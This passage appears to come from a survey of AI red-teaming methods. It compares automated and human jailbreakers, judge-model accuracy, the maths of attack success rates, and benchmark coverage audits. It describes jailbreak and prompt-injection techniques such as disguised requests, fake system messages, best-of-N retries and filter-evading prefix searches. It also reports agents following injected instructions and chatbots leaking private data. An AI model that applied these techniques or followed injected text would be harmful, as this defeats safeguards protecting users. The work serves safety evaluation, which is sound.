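RedTopic's attacker, a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, receives a snippet from an ordinary Reddit post and writes a harmful prompt set in that situation. The reward first combines the harmfulness of the reply with its topic diversity, then combines the result with how closely the reply fits the snippet. Both steps use a harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which stays low if either *a* or *b* is low, so even an especially harmful reply earns a low reward if its topic is repetitive.

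The table gives the results on GPT-4o for the methods that choose their own topics.

| Method | Attack success rate | Average topic diversity (× 100) | Topic diversity per 100 prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (Perez and colleagues' method) | 37.7% | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 82.4% | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 1.1 | 0.88 |
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 1.7 | 1.35 |
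| RedTopic | 23.6% | 13.9 | 3.23 |

DiveR-CT produced the most varied wording in its own paper's tests but covered few topics here. RedTopic had the highest score in the last column on all seven target models that Ding and colleagues tried, but its lead on DeepSeek-R1 was narrow, at 3.67 against 3.51 for a fixed collection of jailbreaks.

The comparison favours RedTopic, because its training rewarded the same measure that the researchers used to rank the methods. When they added topic diversity to DiveR-CT's reward, its score rose from 1.35 to 2.31, which closed about half of the gap with RedTopic. Ding and colleagues also go too far in interpreting the last column as the number of distinct weaknesses found, because an attacker could raise the score just by succeeding more often with the same mix of topics.

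RedTopic doesn't use a list of harms, but its classifier limits it, much as DiveR-CT's did. Llama Guard may place an unfamiliar kind of harm close to a familiar one, and then the attacker gets little reward for finding it. The tester also has no grid showing which subjects the attacker never raised.

An experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests why lists of harms remain hard to turn into effective tests. When they replaced the Reddit snippets with the names and descriptions of broad harms, average topic diversity doubled to 28, but the success rate fell to 7%. This may be because a bare statement of the harm gave the attacker nothing to disguise the request with.

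### Failures that nobody had listed

Perez and colleagues generated their 500,000 questions without a list of harms, and looked for patterns only after the chatbot had answered. Some of the failing questions clustered around subjects that few people would put in a taxonomy. Questions about embarrassing moments, or about the chatbot's favourite things, tended to draw vulgar or sexual replies. The *k*-means program grouped questions only by the average of their word embeddings, so one fault may be scattered across several clusters. Perez and colleagues advise testers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common in use.

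They used the same 500,000 questions to look for leaked training data. They counted a leak whenever a reply repeated 13 consecutive words from a training document, and found 1,709 leaks, or about one in every 290 replies. In 821 of these, the chatbot repeated a passage that appeared only once in the training data. Some leaks followed a question that asked for a quotation. In another case, the chatbot presented a blogger's favourite books as its own. An outside tester with black-box access could have sent the same questions but couldn't have counted the leaks, because the check requires the training data.

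Perez and colleagues tested each type of contact detail separately, which revealed differences that a single privacy score would have hidden. They changed the heading to one about phone numbers and generated 100,000 questions, then did the same for email addresses, home addresses and US social security numbers. The chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 replies. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 were in the training data, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot offered a hospital's number as its own, and sometimes gave out a suicide hotline where it didn't belong, which could delay people who need the service. It also produced 749 email addresses from the training data, some of them belonging to private individuals. But it gave only one home address, apparently invented, and only one social security number that might have been real.

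In the group-bias experiment, the attacker model also generated the groups to ask about. The researchers gave it 31 legally protected or commonly studied groups as examples, and it produced 10,000 more. It also wrote 100,000 question templates with a blank for the group's name. The researchers put the groups into the templates and measured how often the chatbot's replies about each group were offensive. The replies were relatively favourable about Jains and Sufi Muslims, and more often offensive about white men and other majority groups. Perez and colleagues suspected that the chatbot's written introduction skewed its replies in favour of minorities whose values matched the text. Some of the generated groups were useless ("gnomes", for example), so the researchers recommend using the method only to find candidates for a person to review.

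Finally, Perez and colleagues had the attacker model hold whole conversations with the chatbot, up to eight turns each, and generated 4,000 conversations for each method. When the attacker was trying to provoke it, the chatbot tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on. It was also more likely to be offensive if all its earlier replies had been offensive. They conclude that a developer should end conversations that turn offensive early. The results are consistent with that advice but don't prove it, because the questioner may have been more provocative in conversations with several offensive replies.

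Zhang and colleagues later combined long conversations with a taxonomy. Each conversation opened with one of their generated questions, and an attacker model trained on 38,961 human red-teaming dialogues continued it for five rounds. Safety scores fell in every round for four of the six target models, but for Mistral and Zephyr they fell and then recovered. Single-question tests would miss much of this change, and how much they miss varies by model.

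### Would other methods have found them?

Ding and colleagues divide attack methods by whether they start from a harmful goal that someone has supplied. GCG, which uses gradient search, and PAIR both do, so neither would find a misdirected hospital number unless a tester had thought of that failure and written a score for it. This limit comes more from how people use gradient search than from the method itself. For example, a tester who thought to check for leaks could use gradient search to look for leaked training text.

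Whether people would have found these failures by hand depends partly on how common they were. About 3.2% of the replies to questions about phone numbers contained a phone number. If questions typed by hand had done equally well, a person asking 50 would have had about an 80% chance of seeing a number, so the hard part was thinking to ask. For a leak that occurs in one reply out of 290, a person would need about 200 questions to have an even chance of seeing one, and would probably not recognise it. The bias against particular groups is harder still to find by hand, because it exists only as a difference between averages, and any single rude reply about white men could be chance.

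The case for broad generation is therefore strongest for failures that are rare or that appear only in averages over many replies, and weaker for common failures in a domain that someone forgot to test. None of these experiments gave human testers the same aims and time, so the advantage over them is inferred from the failure rates, not measured.

Generators have blind spots whether or not they use a taxonomy. A heading about questions to ask someone is unlikely to produce a request for malicious code. Perez and colleagues point out that an attacker model's training data leads it to produce more tests about some topics and groups than others, and they relied on a large volume of tests and on new headings to compensate. They also expected a model to be good at finding its own faults. In one case the attacker generated a request for the email address of a specific organisation, which the target,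 a copy of the same model, had memorised, and another company's model might never have generated that request.

These blind spots are a reason to use both approaches. A tester could spend most of the budget on tests drawn from a taxonomy and the rest on a generator that works without one, then add an entry to the taxonomy whenever a cluster of failures doesn't fit the existing entries.

### Auditing a test set

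A coverage audit is a check for what an existing set of tests leaves out. A simple way to do one is to relabel the set with another set's taxonomy, as Zhang and colleagues did for self-harm. But tests on different subjects can expose the same weakness, and tests on the same subject can expose different ones. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare remedies instead of subjects.

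The researchers audited three safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools such as email and bank transfers. For each benchmark case, a language model writes a rule that would have prevented the unsafe action. A program selects a small set of rules that together cover the benchmark, and a person removes duplicates. The researchers then add these rules to the agent's instructions and run new test cases. The uncovered rate is the share of new cases in which the agent still does something unsafe, meaning that the benchmark's rules didn't cover them.

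A generator creates the new cases, starting from the agent's tools. It lists sequences of actions and where each could go wrong, then invents users and situations for them. The users are well-meaning or vague, not attackers. In one case, the agent had to reply to an invoice email and use its payment link. It replied to the right email but took the link from another, possibly malicious one.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the uncovered rate was between 52% and 70% in four environments of the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark. When a model wrote unsafe cases without the list of action sequences, the rate was 20% to 32%. A rival method that starts from eight categories of risk, rather than from the tools, did better in several of the 36 comparisons. Chen and colleagues then tested five stronger models, all released in 2025, in five environments of the same benchmark.

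| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5-haiku | Gemini-3-flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 9.8% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 45.0% |
| Health | 13.4% | 17.6% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Travel | 8.0% | 26.8% | 25.6% | 21.2% | 46.4% |
| Social media | 7.6% | 22.8% | 20.4% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Bank | 6.6% | 10.8% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |

GPT-5 did best of the models in every environment, but the models didn't all do worst in the same one. GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek did worst in health, while Claude and Qwen did worst in travel. Claude's rate in travel was more than twice its rate in banking. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a domain needs less testing because another company's model did well in it.

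A case may remain unsafe because the benchmark never tested anything like it or because the agent is bad at applying a rule to a new situation, and these rates don't separate the two causes. Chen and colleagues partly credit GPT-5's low rates to its skill at applying rules to new situations. Their judge model was right only 91.5% of the time in an earlier test, so GPT-5's lowest figures could consist largely of judging errors. "Health" here means carrying out tasks with health-related tools, so the table doesn't show how safely these models answer medical questions in a chat.

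Chen and colleagues also ran the audit with increasing budgets in two environments. The uncovered rate rose at first and then levelled off. A plateau is a practical place to stop, but it may only mean that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of tests.

### How an average hides a weak domain

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 independent tests in each of 12 domains. The chatbot fails 0.8% of the tests in eleven of the domains, or eight tests per domain. In the twelfth, advice about medicines, it fails 15%, or 150 tests. Its overall failure rate is about 2% (238 of 12,000 tests). A tester who looked only at that rate would judge this chatbot about as safe as one that fails 2% of the tests in every domain, and would miss its high failure rate on medicines.

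The average also depends on how many tests each domain gets. If a generator had raised medicines in only 120 of the 12,000 tests and spread the rest over the other domains, the expected number of failures would be about 113. The overall failure rate would drop to 0.9% with no change in the chatbot.

A tester who looks at each domain separately needs few tests to find the weak one. With 50 tests per domain, or 600 in all, medicines would produce seven or eight failures on average, and each of the other domains would usually produce none or one. A short first pass, spread evenly across domains, can therefore show a human tester or a white-box analyst where to start.

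It is much harder to show that a domain is safe. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a million such questions a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

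That bound applies to one domain. Any of the 12 bounds could be wrong, so a tester who wants 95% confidence in all of them at once needs more than 95% confidence in each. This takes about 550 clean tests per domain instead of 300.

The tests must also be independent, and generated tests often aren't. If the 300 tests are ten questions in 30 wordings each, and the chatbot treats every wording alike, the tester has only ten independent results. Finding no failures in ten tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%. This is a practical reason to care about the similarity check in Rainbow Teaming and the topic measure in RedTopic.

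Even with independent tests, the bound holds only for inputs like those the tester sampled. It doesn't cover harms missing from the taxonomy, attackers who adapt to the replies, or languages that weren't tested. Zhang and colleagues varied the harm and the way of asking, as did Samvelyan and colleagues, but neither team made language a dimension of its safety tests. A chatbot could pass all their English questions and still fail when asked the same things in Swahili.

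A generator can easily add languages, but each one leaves fewer tests for every combination of domain and language. If the tester in the example divides the 12,000 tests among 12 domains and ten languages, each combination gets 100 tests, and one that shows no failures could still have a failure rate of up to 3%. Adding six ways of asking makes 720 combinations with about 17 tests each. A combination with no failures could then have a failure rate of about 16%, which is higher than the rate for medicines that the tester was trying to detect.

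## Judging the answers and counting failures

These calculations assumed that the tester knows which answers are failures. Few teams can read 12,000 answers closely, so a judge sorts them first. The judge can be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a language model or a person, and its mistakes affect every failure rate the tester calculates.

### Four kinds of judge

Judging answers with keyword rules takes the least computation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful unless the reply began with a stock refusal phrase. This rule wrongly records a successful attack when the model rambles without refusing, and misses one when the model apologises and then complies. Purpura and colleagues note that rules that search for forbidden words can't recognise a harmful idea expressed in words that aren't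 on the list.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples. Content moderation classifiers estimate whether a text is harmful, but a reply can be abusive without answering the request, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language. A classifier trained on jailbreaks avoids some of these errors, though it may still do badly on kinds of harm missing from its training data.

A language-model judge reads the request and the reply, then follows written instructions to assess the reply. Some judges give a single verdict. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Mu tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. On a set of 400 answers, JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongReject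 89.5%, and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. The developers of JADES also built that dataset, which may favour their judge, but JADES also ranked first on another team's set of 330 answers.

Testers check all of these judges against people, who also disagree with each other. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and the score corrects for chance. Some disagreements are about the labelling rules rather than the answer. For example, if someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, testers must decide whether to class the reply as a refusal or as evasive. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) found that classing such replies as evasive raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points.

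### How often judges are wrong

Several papers compare their language-model judges with people. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) looked for failures caused by an AI agent's stored memories, and *SARSteer* (2025) tested models that take spoken input. The table lists their results alongside those for the experts' 270 answers and for JailbreakBench, a single-verdict judge in Mu's comparison. Some of the counts are calculated from percentages in the papers.

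| Where the judge was used | Answers or pairs checked | Agreement with people | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 855 | 91% | 80 | 0 | 50% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 43 | 3 | 81% |
| Mu (JailbreakBench judge) | 330 | 85% | 30 | 18 | 65% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 87% | 10 | 26 | 94% |

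Agreement was similar in all four, but the errors were very different. The SARSteer judge often flagged a safe answer because of its topic, while the judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* missed subtle harms. That paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but that is 26 misses divided by all 270 answers. Divided by the true failures alone, the rate is about 13%. High agreement can also come from easy cases. Only 73 of the 330 answers in Mu's set were jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time.

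Bin Safi gave eight judge models the same 900 answers and the same instructions. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none as compliance, yet its labels matched the reference judge's on 78% of the answers because most were clear refusals. The judges could also label an answer "evasive", and three small models gave that label to most of the compliant answers, especially those written as fiction or history. The small models had to give one-word verdicts, so they might do better if they could reason first.

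A tester can catch this error without human labels by counting how often the judge uses each label. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 180 answers evasive and none compliant, which would be a warning. Even without the three small models, the highest compliance rate among the judges was two to three times the lowest on both sets. Volunteers labelled about 90 to 100 answers from each set, using slightly different labels, and put compliance at 27% and 28%, higher than any of the eight judges did.

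A judge's errors can also vary by content domain. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of leading models. Their judge scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted a success only if all three scores were high enough. Against 600 human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks. It missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model with equally weak safeguards in both domains would get different measured failure rates. The true error rates may be higher, because the team rechecked only answers where the judge and the human labellers disagreed.

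### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests, and the target model fails 100 of them. The judge flags 90% of the failures and correctly passes 95% of the harmless answers. It therefore flags 90 real failures and 495 harmless answers (5% of 9,900). Only about 15% of the 585 flagged answers are real failures, even though the judge classified about 95% of all answers correctly.

In general, the share of flags that are real is

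*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the true failure rate, *s* is the share of failures that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the target failed 10% of the tests, two-thirds of the same judge's flags would be real. With the original 100 failures, a judge that caught every one would raise the share only from 15% to 17%. Cutting *f* from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

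*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem in real tests. People checked 6,642 answers that a StrongReject judge had flagged in attacks on four open models. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, but the paper swaps the percentages for the harmful and harmless groups, so the figure is in some doubt.

Unreviewed flags waste the time of whoever receives them next. A person would need about 29 hours to read the 585 cases at three minutes each, and would spend 25 of those hours on harmless answers. A human jailbreaker who started from the unreviewed list would mostly build on attacks that had never worked. A white-box analyst who compared the model's activations on refused and flagged requests could fail to notice that about 85% of the flagged group were false alarms, and any pattern she found might show what causes the judge's errors instead of why the model fails.

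A second judge could shorten the list of flagged answers. If it were equally accurate and made independent errors, the two judges would agree on about 106 flags, 81 of them real. But judges often make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with human labels and found kinds of request on which nearly all of the judges agreed and were usually wrong. Overall, the four did little better than chance. That result applies only to answers that StrongReject had already flagged, which are harder to judge than an ordinary mix of answers.

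The ten failures that the judge missed in the example are worse than the false alarms. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but nobody reviews an answer that the judge has cleared. The failure counts as a pass, and the developers may release the model without fixing it. A tester who read 300 randomly chosen answers from the 9,415 that the judge cleared would have only about a 27% chance of finding one of the ten. Reading answers that the judge almost flagged, or those from domains where it is known to miss many failures, would be more efficient.

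### What attack success rate measures

Testers can calculate the attack success rate per test or per request. The rate per test is the number of failures divided by the number of test cases. The rate per request is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one test case caused a failure. Suppose a tester tries 100 forbidden requests 50 times each and records 150 failures, spread over 40 of the requests. The rate is 3% per test but 40% per request.

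Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreak studies usually report the attack success rate per request, and that many don't explain clearly how they calculated it. The name suggests a rate per test instead.

If every try has the same chance *p* of causing a failure, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *k* tries is

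1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published attack sampled that many replies to each request. Its developers reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient search, but GCG got only one reply per request, so those figures don't show which attack is better.

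Repeating a plain request can also look like a powerful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high randomness setting, and recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, using about 50 tries and a slightly different judge. A new attack should therefore beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

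Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms. Suppose a model never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers at random. After 50 tries at each request, 92% of the requests would have at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

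### Why tries are rarely independent

Real attempts seldom fit the formula. A model with its randomness switched off may give the same reply to the same prompt every time, and different wordings of the same trick tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who revises each message after reading the last reply changes the chance of success as the test goes on.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose ten of 100 requests have a 10% chance of success on each try and the other 90 have none. The average chance is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 63% of the requests after 100 tries. The real figure would be about 10%, because only ten of the requests can succeed.

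In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how success grew with repeated tries and reviewed every flagged response by hand. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a chance of about 0.5% would explain the 41%, but nearly all the requests would then have succeeded well before 10,000 tries.

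### Comparing two success rates

A tester comparing two attacks or two models needs to use the same requests, number of tries, judge, access and safeguards for both.

Some sets of "harmful" requests include some that a model may properly answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had classed as banned political activity. One clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. Counting an answer to any of the ten as a failure would make a model that answered them all look much less safe than it was. Testing only a few requests per domain also makes the results less certain, even when the requests are well chosen.

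Using the same judge on both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The expected measured rate is

*A* = *s*α + *f*(1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, and *s* and *f* are the judge's rates of correct and false flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It still reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless answers from the first model, while the figures for the second are 76% and 16%. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each model and each attack.

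A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (*A* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example with 585 flags, the measured rate is 5.85%, and the correction gives the true rate of 1%. But when failures are rare, a small error in *f* can change the corrected rate a lot. If the tester believed that *f* was 5.5% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be only 0.4%. Reading the flagged answers is safer in such cases.

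Differences in access and safeguards are harder to correct afterwards. An attacker that sees token probabilities, as GPT-Red often did, has an advantage over one that sees only replies. Hughes and colleagues turned off an optional safety filter when attacking Google's Gemini models, so their rates don't apply to products that keep the filter on. Timm and colleagues tested models through the companies' public interfaces, where developers can add safeguards around the model. They also recorded how much reasoning each model did before answering, because more reasoning generally makes jailbreaks harder.

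### A usable failure record

To repair a model, a developer needs a record of each failure that lets someone else reproduce it, as well as the success rate. The table shows a possible record for the chatbot that gave out private phone numbers.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The complete conversation, with the developer's instructions and any attached documents |
| Full answer | The whole reply, including any warnings, and a note on whether the number is real |
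| Model version | The exact version and the date of the test |
| Settings | Randomness, amount of reasoning, available tools and active filters |
| Repeat rate | 4 failures in 20 reruns |
| Domain | Privacy, phone numbers |
| Severity | High, because the number belongs to a private person |
| Judgement | The judge's version, instructions and verdict, and the human reviewer's decision |

The repeat rate matters because many failures are intermittent. Hughes and colleagues found that inputs that had succeeded once worked again only about 20% of the time. If a developer attempted a repair that did nothing and then reran one of these inputs once, there would be about an 80% chance of seeing no failure. Even with ten reruns, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing no failures, so a regression test has to run such an input many times.

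Severity needs its own field because judges mostly measure compliance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated answers on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. A partial answer about a dangerous pathogen can do more damage than a complete answer about a minor fraud, so the reviewer has to consider what someone could do with the answer. In technical domains, this may take a specialist.

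The tester should record the judge's details because its verdicts can change too. Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times on the first set of 900 answers, and the verdicts differed on 12.1% of them. The tester should also log failed attempts, since nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparison because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

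## Human jailbreakers and what automated tests give them

Developers still rely on people to attack their models by hand, even though some automated attacks now cost only a few cents each. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's earliest tests as mostly manual, including an early 2022 test of the image generator DALL·E 2 by outside experts.

### How a skilled person works

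A skilled jailbreaker first tries to work out why a chatbot refused. The model may have reacted to a single word, the subject, or what looked like a bad purpose, or it may have answered and had its reply blocked by a filter. The jailbreaker guesses the cause and writes the next message to test that guess. If removing a suspicious word gets the same question answered, that word was probably the trigger. If the same stock phrase comes back however the question is worded, a filter is more likely.

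Attempts that half work are also useful. One message may get the model to discuss a forbidden subject in general terms, while another gets a detailed answer to a milder question. Neither is a jailbreak, but a tester who keeps notes can try them together. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red teamers. The jailbreaks ranged from single tricks to combinations of several.

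The tester also has to know whether an answer would help someone do harm. A chatbot can produce a fluent, confident laboratory procedure that would never work, and a judge model may count it as a success. A biologist is more likely to spot a missing step. For this reason, some tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards used scoring guides written by experts, according to OpenAI's system card for that model (2026).

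People outside the field can find jailbreaks too. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 9 of 46 participants opened with something close to a plain request. But some of the novices reinvented known strategies, such as disguising the purpose of a request, and found a new way to disguise it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), an early study of how people attack language models, defined such attacks as manual, "limit-seeking" work that people often do in teams. Verma and colleagues report that its participants named curiosity, fun and concern among their main motives, as well as professional and social reasons.

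### A competition that people won

The largest direct comparison with an automated attacker comes from Nasr and colleagues' competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. It tested prompt injection, so its results may not carry over to jailbreaks. In each challenge, an AI agent carried out a task for a simulated user, such as handling messages or travel plans. The competitor tried to make the agent do something else, such as email a stranger, by writing text that the organisers placed in the material the agent would read.

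Competitors had grey-box access, meaning they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus one for each token it used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. This encouraged people to keep shortening an attack after it had worked.

The automated attacker was a search program. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some earlier attempts, using the target's replies and another model's scores from 1 to 10. The program could send up to 800 queries per scenario, where a scenario was a particular combination of task, model and defence. Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated test.

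For each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the search broke 69% of them. Individual experts did much less well than this combined human result. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. If 200 people each had a 2% chance of success, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one succeeded. The search ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues note that its results varied a lot from run to run, and they expect several independent runs would have raised its score considerably.

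People needed fewer queries, however. The best participant used as few as 50, while the search usually made little progress after its first 100 to 200. Nasr and colleagues also reviewed the strategies the search had tried, such as encodings, other languages and fake system messages, and noticed none that was completely new.

### A platform where automation did better

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a free online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. Users solve a challenge by getting a secret string out of the system, and the platform checks the string automatically. The study covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

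The researchers sorted the users' sessions into manual and automated ones. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on some of them only a handful of users had automated anything.

Two sessions show how automated and manual methods differ. In one, a program tried 613 variations on a request for data from a protected table, more than most people would have tried, before a small misspelling got the data out. In the other, a person got a secret string on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a word game.

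How the researchers sorted the sessions may explain part of the gap. Their first rules labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated. Someone who typed three messages and gave up therefore counted as a manual failure, whereas anyone who wrote a script had already put in some effort. Mulla and colleagues also think they mislabelled some regular human typing as automated, which would credit automation with the work of patient people.

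Users chose when to automate, so the automated and manual groups probably differed in skill too. About 41% of users solved no challenges, and one user sent about 18% of all attempts.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. But people are unlikely to write a script for a problem they can solve by hand in two minutes, so the difference doesn't show that manual attacks are faster on the same problem.

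### Six hours against GPT-5.5

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and found a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. According to OpenAI, it took six hours of expert red teaming to develop. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a news summary of the institute's account, describes the same jailbreak but omits the development time.

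OpenAI doesn't say how many experts shared those six hours, how many requests they tested, or how much they already knew from attacking earlier models. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

Six hours is also a poor guide to how long other models would take to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed fortyfold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. The GPT-5.5 result shows that a few hours of skilled work could defeat a leading model's safeguards, but not that people were better than software, because OpenAI reports no automated attack with the same goal and budget.

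### Why the results disagree

| | Prompt-injection competition | Crucible | GPT-5.5 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Make an AI agent carry out a hidden instruction | Get a secret string out of a system | Find one jailbreak for all the forbidden cyber requests supplied |
| **People** | More than 500 competitors of mixed skill | 1,674 users, many of them casual | Expert red teamers |
| **Automated attacker** | One search run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Whatever the users built | None reported |
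| **Human success means** | Anyone breaks the scenario | The same user solves the challenge | The jailbreak works on every request |
| **Result** | People 100%, search 69% | Manual 47.6%, automated 69.5% | Jailbreak found in six hours |

Much of the disagreement between the first two studies comes from how they count success. Nasr and colleagues treated everyone in the competition as one attacker, while Mulla and colleagues scored each user separately. If Mulla and colleagues had also counted a challenge as solved when anyone solved it, the two methods would be nearly tied in their data, with manual work solving 28 of 30 challenges and automation solving 29.

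Automated sessions could also succeed more often just by making more attempts, even if their attacks are no better. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8.0 in a manual one, but the first figure can't be right. With 868 automated sessions, it would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, close to the overall rate on Crucible, 8 attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and 72 attempts 77% of the time.

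The success rate per attempt can also be misleading. In 17 of 30 pairings of a model and a defence in the competition, a larger share of submissions worked with the defence than without it. The rate depended on who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted an attack that had already worked, so the defences probably didn't help the attackers.

The tasks differed too. Tasks involving a secret string suit automation because a program can check immediately whether an attempt succeeded. Judging whether a long answer about software vulnerabilities would help a criminal is much harder to automate, as is finding one method that works on every request in a domain. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which beat the human entrants in a rebuilt competition, also worked towards fixed goals that a program could check.

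### Stronger automated attackers

The automated attackers in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are stronger. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacker model's weights during the attack on each forbidden request, and trains the model to produce one very good attempt rather than a good average. With 120 samples per request, its average attack success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a Best-of-N baseline. Both figures are for automated methods, so they don't show how *Red-TTT* compares with human jailbreakers.

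Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic give an indirect comparison. They ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box method that searches for a prefix that gets a request past the filters. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got 92% to 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's current filter, depending on the model. The next best jailbreak in their collection reached 84% on two of the three models, and most of the others almost never got through.

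This comparison favours the automated method. Boundary Point Jailbreaking searched for a way past the filters Anthropic was using, whereas the other jailbreaks were fixed templates. Some of the templates had come from Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, so the company had had a chance to strengthen its filters against them. The people who wrote the templates might have done much better if they could have adapted them to the new filter.

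OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while expert testers looked for gaps. OpenAI's 2026 system card for the model reports that the search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on a single chip.

### What a person can take from an automated run

Suppose the company with the chatbot has run 12,000 automated tests in 12 domains and can pay for 40 hours of expert time. If the experts start with no information, they may spend the first day finding failures the company already knows about. The automated results can save them some of this time in four steps.

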